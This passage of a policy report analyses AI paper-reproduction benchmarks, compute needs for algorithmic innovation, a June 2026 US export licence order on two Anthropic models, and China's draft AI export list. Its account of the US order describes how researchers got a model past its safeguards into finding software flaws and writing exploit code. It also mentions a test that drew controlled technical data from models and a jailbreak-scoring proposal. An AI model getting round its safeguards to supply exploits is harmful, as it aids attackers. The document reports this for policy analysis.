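No agent recovered more than 20% on average without help. OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 40% with pseudocode. With prose alone it recovered between 16% and 26%, depending on how the surrounding program organised its attempts, and with the imitation paper between 12% and 25%. The best result, 46%, came from all three hints together. This model recovered roughly twice as much with pseudocode as with prose about the same change, so a rule based on content might reasonably treat pseudocode as a separate step between an idea and working code.

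The hints didn't help every model, however. DeepSeek's R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, probably because it tried a complicated change and broke the program. When Zhao and colleagues added documentation for a new software component to one task, both models did slightly worse. The agents also couldn't build on their own work, as a human team can even after getting a paper only half right. Starting from its own earlier programs, o3-mini recovered about 60% of the first improvement, 20% of the second and nothing of the third.

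Stronger models need less explanation, so the advantage of pseudocode over prose should shrink as models improve. These results do not show whether it has already shrunk for the best models of 2026.

### Details a paper leaves out

Some of what a paper omits is common practice that specialists take for granted, such as how to prepare a standard set of images. Zhao, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *AUTOREPRODUCE*, built a system that looks for these details in the code of the works a paper cites. They tested it on 13 papers. With the best model they tried, its programs ran 94.9% of the time, and their results fell short of the originals by 19.7% on average. PaperCoder, an earlier system that relied on the paper, produced a program that ran in 18% of cases.

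These conventions, which Zhao and co-workers call tacit knowledge, are written down in programs anyone can read, unlike the skill that may have slowed efforts to copy the atomic bomb. Withholding one paper's code therefore protects little if similar code is already public. It protects more when the method is new and no similar methods exist, as was the case with the scaled-up version of Muon when Moonshot first found that it needed weight decay.

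People struggle with incomplete papers too, though a determined expert working from the paper alone succeeds more often than not. The researcher Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers without using the authors' code and, according to Salunkhe and colleagues, succeeded with 162, or 64%. He succeeded much more often when the authors answered his questions. The figure isn't directly comparable with the agents' 12% to 15%, because Raff used other papers, worked over several years and judged success by his own standard.

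### From 21% to better code

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, April 2025), from OpenAI, is the best-known early measurement of this kind. It asked agents to reproduce 20 papers from a 2024 conference without seeing the authors' code. The researchers worked with those authors to divide the papers into 8,316 separate requirements, and gave agents credit for each one they met. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned 21.0% of the available credit, which is not the same as reproducing a fifth of the papers.

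Eight people who held or were working towards doctorates in machine learning tried some of the same papers. On three of those papers, the best human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. The model led at first because it could write a lot of code in an hour, but then it hardly improved. The people kept reading, testing and correcting, and overtook it after about a day.

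That result is now mainly of historical interest. In *ReproAgent*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) scored 73.7% with a system built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a reduced version of the test that leaves out the experiments and marks only whether the code appears to implement the paper correctly. The comparable earlier score is o1's 43.4% on the same version in 2025, so the improvement is 30 points in roughly sixteen months. Part of it comes from the system built around the model, which extracts every requirement from the paper, looks for missing details in related code and checks each file against those requirements.

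Code that looks correct may still not produce a working result. Starace and colleagues found only a weak correlation between scores on the two versions of the test (0.48, where 1 would be perfect). Hu and colleagues point out that a program can run without errors and produce plausible numbers while leaving out the paper's central algorithm.

### Computing power to test ideas

Even a fully detailed paper doesn't give readers the chips to act on it. This matters less when a new method takes few chips to develop or confirm, as has been true of many important methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the computing used for the original papers' experiments on 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half needed no more computing capacity than eight H100s provide, and about half needed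 no more total computation than OpenAI had used to train GPT-2, or around 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could do that much computation in about four days.

The transformer is on the list, and the experiments in its original paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible computation because they are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, and checking that the answer is unchanged doesn't require training a whole model. But some of these nine need many chips for a short time. ZeRO, which splits a model's weights, gradients and optimizer data across chips instead of copying them all onto each one, used about as much hardware as 50 H100s.

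Barnett counted only reported experiments. A team may try twenty ideas before one works, and the other nineteen don't appear in its paper. He also left out later tests on larger models, the earlier work each innovation built on, and whatever closed companies keep secret. His figures therefore understate the resources the inventors used. They may be closer to what a reader of the finished paper would need, because she doesn't have to repeat the failures. When DeepSeek reported that grading individual steps and searching through them hadn't worked, it saved others the work of finding that out.

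A reader of a published method may still need to test it at her own scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The main innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain when tested on small models, and innovations they hadn't tested added less than another tenfold. Most of the remaining gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of computing. They could explain a 6,930-fold gain by extrapolating to large models.

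Suppose a hypothetical method's advantage doubles each time the compute budget grows a hundredfold. If it halves the compute needed to match a model trained with 10^18 FLOP, it cuts the compute needed to match one trained with 10^24 FLOP to a sixteenth. A small laboratory that can afford only the smaller model would see a modest saving and might not bother with the method. Muon seems to show the opposite pattern in Wen and colleagues' tests, with larger savings on small models than on large ones. A small test can therefore make a method look better or worse than it will be in a large run.

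A group with a published paper and a few chips is still not level with a leading company. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites experienced engineers who report that many ideas succeed in small experiments and then scale badly. Finding out which ideas scale takes larger experiments, which cost more and are easier for an inspector to notice. Scher adds that nobody outside the companies knows how much a shortage of computing slows their research. DeepSeek's chief executive, however, is quoted in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* as saying that money had never been his company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were.

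### The gap in late 2026

How hard it is to turn an idea into a working system now depends more on the recipient than on the text. DeepSeek already had a strong model and its own version of the learning algorithm, and it showed something similar ten weeks after a deliberately vague announcement. Students with a complete recipe reproduced the effect on a small scale in a few days. In RECLAIM, an unaided agent given a paper without code usually failed to reproduce a single number from an experiment small enough to run on one chip in four days. If a laboratory published the formulas for the halved-cost method, its large competitors would probably have a working version within weeks, and most other readers would have a program they couldn't afford to try on a large model.

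The coding part of the gap is closing quickly. Scores on the code-only test rose from 43.4% to 73.7% in less than a year and a half, and the later score comes from a model released in 2025. This trend can't be extrapolated with much confidence, because the two systems differ in more than the model and full replication has proved harder than writing plausible code. But turning a paper into a program takes less work every few months, which weakens any rule that relies on that work as a barrier.

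Testing, by contrast, has become more expensive. Barnett found that the computation behind new innovations, excluding those that need almost none, grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while the computing power a dollar buys grew by a factor of only about 1.3. The cost of these experiments has therefore roughly doubled every year. If the trend continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s to develop. That is a small fraction of what a leading company owns, so the expense would hold back universities and small firms much more than another company like DeepSeek.

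## The US licence order on two Anthropic models in June 2026

People who can't afford to act on a published method can usually still pay to use a finished model. In June 2026 the US government stopped foreigners from using two such models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, by telling their developer, Anthropic, that it needed an export licence. The order lasted eighteen days. The government had tried to control advanced models once before, with a January 2025 rule that covered only their weights.

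### Entry 4E091

The Biden administration published the earlier rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, in its last week in office. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That is about 100,000 times the computation OpenAI used for GPT-2, and it would take 30,000 H100 chips roughly a hundred days.

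This threshold test was easy to apply because developers know how much computation they have used, but better training methods undermine it. If a model needs 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP with the old method, the laboratory can train an equally good one with 0.8 × 10^26 using the method that halves the computation, and the weights fall outside the entry. Officials would have to keep lowering the threshold as methods improved, and they would struggle to know how far to lower it while laboratories kept their best methods secret.

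The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) explains that the first tier was exempt from licensing, while exporters could expect approval for the second and refusal for the third, which included China. The rule also covered some weights produced abroad, according to its text in ETO AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*. BIS warned American cloud companies to be careful when the US subsidiary of a foreign firm trained an advanced model on their machines and received the weights.

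BIS limited the entry to closed models, so a developer could publish weights trained with any amount of computation. The bureau wrote the EAR's usual exclusion for published technology into the entry.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. One version of its press release said the department had "announced" the rule's rescission, and another said it had "initiated" it. A year later, Congress's auditors found in GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that Commerce had not followed the procedure for repealing the rule, so the rule remained legally in effect.

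When Commerce wrote to Anthropic the following month, the Control List still had an entry for the weights of very large closed models, but the department didn't rely on it. BIS removed the entry on 19 November 2026 as part of a new rule on chips, which the law firm Holland & Knight describes in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look useful for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

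According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The Commerce Department's letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter because the department informs one company that it needs a licence for something the general rules may leave unrestricted. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

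Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It later gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report. It reported that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in resuming sales. But if the results are right, the order denied foreigners help that they could get from a Chinese model.

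The government may have been more worried about what would come next. Fable has Mythos's abilities behind its safeguards, and Anthropic itself thinks someone will probably eventually find a general way around safeguards like these.

The law firm Mayer Brown examined the department's two legal grounds in an analysis on Mondaq. One is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

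The second ground makes some sense for a model that finds software flaws, since any intelligence service would want one, but less for an order that also covered ordinary foreigners, such as an accountant in Toronto. Mayer Brown considers it unprecedented to use this ground for a licence requirement that covers every foreigner in the world.

The firm also faults the department's reasoning because the EAR define technology by the item it relates to, and the letter didn't identify an item. Commerce could have cited the Wassenaar controls on hacking tools, but those exempt reports of flaws to the people who repair them, and Anthropic maintained that Fable had only been finding flaws so that people could repair them.

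A letter to one company also requires fewer procedural steps than a general rule. GAO concluded that Commerce should have submitted even its 2025 press release to Congress, because the release applied to everybody. The law requiring such submissions exempts rules addressed to one identified company, so the letter to Anthropic probably didn't have to go to Congress.

### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which covered only Mythos 5. It exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, certain trusted partners and those partners' foreign employees from the licence requirement. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that around 100 organisations regained access. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because Commerce knew who would be using it.

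The controls on both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ended on 30 June, according to Anthropic's statement. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter of that date, in which he confirmed that neither model needed a licence any longer. However, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* mentions the lifting only for Fable 5 and describes Mythos 5 as still limited to selected American organisations.

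After the licence requirement ended, Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had never offered Mythos 5 to the public, and it continued to consult the government about which additional partners should have access, even though it no longer needed a licence.

Between the first letter and the last, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. It also announced that it would give the government earlier access to future models for testing. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic doesn't describe its promises as a condition for lifting the order, but officials who can shut down a company's newest product overnight have strong leverage when they ask for changes to it.

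### Is using a model an export?

A customer in Toronto who asks Fable 5 a question receives the answer but not the weights. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that remote use of software is not an export as long as the provider doesn't transfer technology or source code. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

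Cloud companies relied on these opinions, and BIS still had them on its website when Commerce wrote to Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, called the order the first known use of its kind.

Commerce treated access to the model as a "release". Under the deemed export rules, a release normally means that a foreign person learns controlled technology or source code. Someone who chats with Fable 5 doesn't learn its weights and couldn't rebuild the model afterwards.

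Congress has also considered a Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. According to WilmerHale, BIS had argued for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the change. This is good evidence against the government's reading, but not conclusive, because legislatures sometimes pass laws to remove doubt about a power that already exists.

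The argument for the government's position is mainly practical. An intelligence service that wants to break into foreign networks needs to know about flaws and how to exploit them. It might learn this in an afternoon of using Mythos 5, without having the weights. Developers of closed models mostly sell access, so a rule limited to weights would cover almost nothing their foreign customers do. Access is also easier to withdraw than a copy of the weights.

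The problem with this argument is its breadth. If using a program on someone else's computer is an export, a company might need a licence to let foreign customers, or its own foreign staff, use its online security scanner. Mayer Brown suggests a narrower reading, in which BIS wanted only to keep dangerous answers from foreigners and wasn't claiming authority over AI models in general.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the order so quickly that the courts may never rule on that argument. Similarly, the Dutch court of appeal never decided whether Fouchier's flu research was basic research.

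In November BIS extended its controls to remote access to chips, this time through a published rule. Its stated aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to evade existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips are going to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Holland & Knight gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly 760 H100s. The rule doesn't restrict papers, but it could make it harder for a Chinese group that has read about a new training method to rent enough chips to test it at scale.

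### When the answer is technical data

An individual answer from an AI model might be an export even if access to the model isn't. The ITAR define technical data by what the information is for, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that some model answers are therefore already controlled, and reports a test by the Law Reform Institute, a policy group.

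The institute worked with an expert on ITAR who had analysed for the State Department whether particular items fell under ITAR. They asked publicly available models from four leading US developers plain questions about several categories of the US Munitions List, without trying to get past the models' safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category.

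The institute presents this as a proof of concept. The phrase "at least one category" doesn't show how often a model gave such answers, or how many questions it took to get them. Nobody built anything to check the answers, so some of the apparent technical data may have been plausible but wrong. The institute also kept the categories secret to avoid giving readers a guide to getting round the controls, so outsiders can't repeat the test. But a determined user who, unlike the institute, tried to get past the safeguards would probably have obtained more.

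A developer's obvious defence is that its model learned from the public internet and that public information is outside the controls. *Just Security* gives three replies. First, a model can produce information that no source contains by combining scattered facts or reasoning beyond them. Second, information on a public website may count as "published" under the EAR but still not be in the "public domain" under the ITAR, which recognise fewer channels of publication. Third, an answer to one customer is a private message, so giving it doesn't publish the information.

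The third reply is weak on its own because the privacy of an answer matters only when the information isn't already public, which is the subject of the first reply. If an answer only repeats a public web page, sending it privately doesn't make it controlled, any more than emailing a newspaper article would. The first reply raises the question Warren avoided in the *Progressive* case, whether a synthesis of public facts can be restricted when each fact is unrestricted. Warren was considering a single article, but a popular model may produce such syntheses constantly, for customers the company can't identify.

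*Just Security* argues that a developer that also runs its model is legally the exporter, because it decides who gets access and which safeguards to install. Civil penalties under the export rules don't depend on fault, so the developer could be liable even if a user had tricked the model. To comply fully, it would need to know each customer's nationality and location and classify each answer, which can take an expert hours. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, could be a deemed export to a South African in the United States, and could be illegal to send to a Russian in Russia. Anthropic's shutdown in June showed how hard it can be to determine even a customer's nationality.

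Someone has to apply this content test in seconds, with no time to consult an official. Blocking every answer about aircraft, radar or chips would make compliance easier but would make the models far less useful to students and engineers. The institute instead wants regulators to be strict about the most sensitive technologies and more flexible about the rest, and to consider whether foreign models give the same answers. The problem is easier to manage inside companies, because an employer knows its staff. It can log how they use unreleased models and restrict access to the riskiest models, as defence contractors do with sensitive files.

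### Papers, posted weights and free speech

The June order apparently did not restrict papers or methods. Neither Anthropic's statements nor Mayer Brown's analysis mentions research papers, training methods or training code. As they describe the order, for eighteen days a French engineer at Anthropic could not ask Fable 5 to check her program, but she could still discuss with colleagues how the company had trained the model. That know-how was probably still EAR99. Anthropic could have published it without a licence, although its own policy is not to.

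The order also gave other developers no test to apply to their own work. Commerce named two products and asked who would receive them, but it set no threshold for training computation or hacking ability that would trigger another order. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish such thresholds under one of its temporary entries on the Control List.

Anthropic has proposed a more general standard for scoring jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Each jailbreak would be scored on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work remains before someone can use it in an attack, and how easily people can find it. The first criterion resembles Shevlane and Dafoe's question about what attackers already have, and the third is close to the difference between an idea and deployable knowledge. A researcher deciding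 how much of a jailbreak to publish could use the same criteria. However, a company that scores jailbreaks of its own models has an interest in low scores.

Posting the weights would have changed the legal position more than publishing a paper would have. If Anthropic had put the weights of Mythos 5 on a public website on 11 June, free for anyone to copy, § 734.7 would have placed them outside the EAR. This assumes that weights are technology or software, as anyone who wants to control them under the EAR must also assume. Commerce could not then have used the military-intelligence provision, because it covers only items subject to the EAR.

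Posting the weights on 13 June, while the letter was in force, would have been much riskier. Anthropic could have argued that publication takes the weights outside the EAR regardless of the letter. The government could have replied that its power to set interim controls comes from the 2018 Act and doesn't depend on an exemption in the regulations. It is unclear who would have won.

The rules are therefore more lenient about releasing a model's weights than about offering access to a hosted model, although releasing weights is more dangerous. Anthropic could answer Amazon's report by adding a classifier to a model on its own machines, but it could not have done this for copies that others had already downloaded. For now, commercial self-interest is the main reason developers don't publish the weights of their best models.

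If Congress or BIS closed this gap, a developer could object that posting weights is speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections anyway. The case against is that a training run produces the numbers and most people who download them only want to run the model. But researchers also exchange weights to study them, much as Bernstein's colleagues used source code, and Olsson's team found induction heads by examining the inner workings of models. Under Krause's approach in the gun-file case, the answer might depend on whether the recipient wanted to study the weights or run them.

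American courts generally expect a licensing system for speech to have clear criteria, prompt decisions and quick access to a judge. The June letter would have fared badly under that standard, since it took effect immediately and, according to Anthropic, didn't explain the danger. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set by statute. Adding these protections would do the government little harm if courts later decided that weights aren't speech. The hard case is a developer about to post dangerous weights the next morning, because no later ruling could retrieve the copies. A court could allow a very short ban and hold a hearing within days. A ban on a paper explaining how Anthropic trained Mythos 5 would be much harder to defend, because the paper would be prose written for people to read.

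## China's draft export list of October 2026

In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed rules under which a Chinese laboratory could need a licence to send abroad the weights, code or design ideas behind China's most advanced models. Foreigners could still pay for answers from those models. The June order did almost the reverse, as it stopped foreigners from using two American models but apparently did not restrict the methods behind them.

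China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) published the proposal, Announcement No. 48, with the Ministry of Science and Technology on 16 October. It would add 40 technologies to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) explains that companies may not export prohibited technologies under any circumstances and need official permission to export restricted ones, which form a much longer list. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts 6 prohibited and 17 restricted technologies among the AI additions.

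The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. The ministries had apparently not published a final list by the start of December. On 20 November the law firm Akin, in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), still described the scope of the controls as unsettled. On 30 November the Commerce Ministry announced controls on some legged robots, but these belong to a separate list of dual-use items. According to Taiwan's United Daily News, the robot controls exempt motion-control technology used for basic research. The ministry's published answers about the AI draft mention no exemption based on purpose.

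A registration requirement in the announcement took effect immediately. Until the final list is in force, anyone exporting one of the 40 technologies must first register with the Commerce Ministry, even if the export had already begun. Exporters must register if they transfer ownership of the technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign party take over its owner. The ministry can add other cases. Registration isn't a licence, and exporters have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, found no earlier revision of the catalogue with an interim registration system, and suggests the government wants the data to help decide what to license.

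### From a model's size to the ideas behind it

The entry for large models begins with a threshold test. It covers any model that took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten on some measure.

The developer would then need a licence to export the model's core technology. This includes the weights, key checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), source code, architecture design, and the technology for training optimisation and inference acceleration (making a finished model answer faster). Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies to check whether they are sending any of these abroad separately from the model. Although the thresholds are based on the model, the control also covers the ideas used to make it. The American entry 4E091, which had the same computation threshold, covered only weights.

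The computation threshold doesn't cover any Chinese model yet. ChinaTalk cites estimates from Epoch AI, a research group, that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. The parameter threshold covers four models released since mid-2024, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max.

The two thresholds give such different results because Chinese developers, who are short of chips, often use a design called mixture of experts. A model of this kind has many parameters but uses only a small share of them for each token. A common estimate of training computation is:

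training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The name of another of the four models, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, indicates that it has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time. If Alibaba had trained it on 40 trillion tokens (an invented figure), the training would have taken about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a quarter of the limit. With every parameter active, the same training would have taken nearly 5.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

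Parameter count is therefore a better measure of the leading Chinese models, but developers can choose it, so a company could stop at 1.9 trillion. Alibaba seems unlikely to do so, since it announced plans in September for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

The ranking trigger is the vaguest. According to ChinaTalk, the measures include overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency, and the draft doesn't name an organisation to do the ranking. Different rankings often disagree. Akin adds that a model's rank is judged at the time of export. A laboratory writing a paper in March may not know whether it will need a licence in June, because a competitor's release could push its model out of the top ten in the meantime.

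A better training method could also bring a model under export control. A method that halves the computation needed for training might keep a model below the computation threshold but put it in the world's top ten for training efficiency. The method would then be part of that model's training optimisation technology, and the laboratory could need a licence to send the method abroad, however small the model was.

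It is also unclear which model a method belongs to if a laboratory uses it first on a model with 300 billion parameters and then on one with 2.5 trillion. The American rules narrow this question with a test of whether the technology is "peculiarly responsible" for crossing a threshold. Neither law firm mentions a similar limit in the Chinese draft, so a cautious laboratory would treat an unpublished method as controlled once any model covered by the entry used it.

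The draft would also control some models because of their training data. It would prohibit exports of models trained on China's "core data" and offered as a service, and restrict those trained on the less sensitive "important data". The Straits Times' account combines the important-data rule with the parameter threshold, but both law firms list them as separate grounds for control. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that these entries could apply even if none of the data left China. The important-data entry doesn't apply if such data make up no more than 0.1% of a model's training data and the developer meets several other conditions, one of which is that the model doesn't reproduce the data in its answers.

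### Access without a licence

The Chinese news site IT之家 (2026) reprinted the Commerce Ministry's questions and answers about the draft. A spokesperson said the controls depend mainly on whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. A foreign customer who uses a restricted model through an app, a website or a paid connection to the company's servers receives only answers, so the draft doesn't cover that use. It also doesn't cover a lightweight version running on the customer's own device, although the ministry hasn't defined "lightweight".

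If the company gives the customer the weights to run abroad, it is exporting the technology, even if it keeps the intellectual property. It is also exporting if it moves the model to its own cloud servers abroad, but in that case it could get an automatic licence.

The US Commerce Department took the opposite view in June, when it treated access to Anthropic's models as a release. China's approach is easier to apply and suits companies that sell cheap AI services to foreigners, but it does little to prevent misuse of hosted models.

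The ministry also said the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain, for example through open-source release or academic papers. Muon would therefore be exempt, even if a laboratory used it to train a model with three trillion parameters. Companies that release AI technology as open source would get automatic licences, which the spokesperson said would basically let them export as soon as they had filed.

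Akin notes that automatic licences would be available only for restricted technologies. The prohibited list includes AI systems that write malicious code and keep altering it to avoid detection, if they meet certain performance thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. If publishing counts as exporting, researchers apparently could not lawfully publish a new technique of this kind.

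### Is a first paper an export?

Suppose a laboratory in Beijing has trained a model with 2.4 trillion parameters and written a paper on its architecture, which isn't public yet. The architecture is core technology because the model passes the parameter threshold. The laboratory needs to know whether publishing the paper would itself be an export.

Publishing a paper may not exempt the architecture it describes from licensing, even though the paper makes that architecture public. The ministry's exclusion covers technology that has "already" become public, and the ministry treats open-sourcing separately, as an export with an automatic licence. If releasing code immediately took it outside the controls, nobody would need that licence. OhmyNews' *중국, AI 모델·에이전트 기술 수출 제한한다*, a Korean analysis, also reads the draft as treating the release of a new model as an export.

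The ministry lists open-sourcing among the cases for automatic licences, but mentions academic papers only in the exclusion for public technology. If this wording is taken literally, the stricter reading means the laboratory could get an automatic licence to release the model's weights and code, but might need an ordinary licence to publish only the paper, which reveals much less. Officials probably didn't intend this, and could avoid it by treating a paper as a form of open-sourcing or by stating that publication needs no licence.

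The registration rules don't settle the question either. An open-source licence lets foreigners use the technology, so releasing weights fits the second case for registration quite well. A paper that only describes an architecture doesn't transfer ownership, license anything or change who controls the laboratory. The registration form asks about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. It also asks for the recipient, but a paper on a public website has no particular recipient.

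IT之家 reported on 23 October, citing a social media account run by the state broadcaster, that DeepSeek and the AI company MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and foreign licensing. Registration can therefore take less than a week, at least for prominent companies in the first days of a new policy. The report doesn't mention a paper published on its own.

US rules are much clearer on this point, since § 734.7 of the EAR makes a manuscript free of control once it is submitted for publication. On its stricter reading, the Chinese draft is closer to the EU's guidance, under which an intention to publish isn't enough. One of the draft's biomedical entries supports this reading because it depends on actual disclosure. It covers methods for discovering "globally novel" drug targets, meaning targets that nobody has disclosed through patents, papers, conferences or other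 public channels. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) infers that a patent may count as disclosure from its publication date, not its filing date. The AI entries may work differently.

The difference matters most during peer review. If the laboratory submits its unpublished paper to a conference in Vienna, foreign reviewers will read about the architecture months before the public does. Unlike an American author, the laboratory might need a licence before submitting the paper, or might have to post it online first, under an automatic licence if it could get one.

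The Chinese draft may be more lenient than US rules in one respect. The ministry mainly considers whether technology leaves China, so the laboratory could apparently explain the architecture to a foreign engineer in its Beijing office. In the United States, the same explanation could be a deemed export. It is unclear what Chinese officials would expect of the engineer when she went home.

### The sale of Manus

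The registration rule about foreign takeovers closely fits the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents. OhmyNews reports that Manus moved from Beijing to Singapore in May 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December for more than $2 billion. The Commerce Ministry reviewed the deal, and in March 2026 the authorities summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, and barred them from leaving China. According to ChinaTalk, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, then led a security review that resulted in the purchase being reversed.

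Under the new rules, officials could stop a similar sale by refusing an export licence if the company's technology was on the final list. According to ChinaTalk, a company could no longer avoid this by moving its headquarters first. That seems right if its technology is still in China, and taking listed technology to Singapore would itself be an export.

The rule is less effective against people who leave one at a time. Meta would have acquired both the team's software and its knowledge of how to build agents. If five of the team's engineers resigned and took jobs in California, they would take their know-how with them without changing who owned the technology. Barring Xiao and Ji from leaving China prevented this more directly than an export licence could, but frequent use of such bans would give talented founders a strong reason to leave early.

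### Security, competition and openness

The Commerce Ministry says the AI additions are meant to keep dangerous technology, such as malicious-code generators, from people who might attack infrastructure, and to encourage open-source development and cooperation. The state news agency Xinhua quotes a ministry spokesperson as saying that most AI technology will remain free to export and that the revision isn't aimed at any particular country. *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management*, an article in the state-run Global Times, adds that American investment restrictions have led some US funds to make Chinese companies relocate. It cites an AI video company that closed its Shenzhen entity and moved its team and technology to the United States.

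The security argument fits the entries on malicious code and vulnerability discovery, but it explains little of the large-model entry. A model's worldwide usage has little to do with how dangerous it is. The ministry also plans to remove technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced, which makes more sense for protecting a lead than for preventing attacks. A government mainly worried about misuse would be unlikely to grant automatic licences for releasing weights that anyone can copy.

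ChinaTalk sorts the AI entries into those that protect intellectual property and those that protect state security, and puts frontier models in the first group. It adds that Xi Jinping has described protecting intellectual property as a matter of national security, so officials may not see the two aims as separate. In KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, the analyst Lian Jye Su interprets the draft as a response to Western demands for sovereignty over key technologies.

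Outside observers worry about how the rules will affect Chinese companies' openness, which ChinaTalk considers the main source of their success abroad. Publishing weights and architectures has won these companies foreign users' trust but cost them some revenue. Because the draft excludes public technology, ChinaTalk expects it to encourage companies to release their largest models before the list becomes final. The Straits Times expects the draft to add to uncertainty in an industry that already faces strict content controls and possible US sanctions.

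If companies become more cautious, they may cut detail from their technical reports before they stop releasing weights. Weights bring in users, and a company that releases them has a fairly clear route to an automatic licence. A chapter on how the model was trained brings in few users and raises the unsettled question about papers, so the company's lawyers may advise leaving it out. DeepSeek published such a chapter for R1, and students in California used it to reproduce the effect within days.

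The draft's effect also depends on how automatic the licences stay. In the summer, Chinese officials were considering tougher measures. According to a Reuters report relayed by World Journal (世界新聞網), the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreigners' access to the best Chinese models, including some with open weights. Officials also considered making laboratories delay a release if a review found sensitive technology in it, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by 張偉倫 of the Hong Kong site HK01. The October draft doesn't go that far. But if open-sourcing remains an export that needs a licence, the ministry could later impose such delays by narrowing the conditions for automatic approval, without changing the list of controlled technologies.

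## A draft treaty that would ban some AI research

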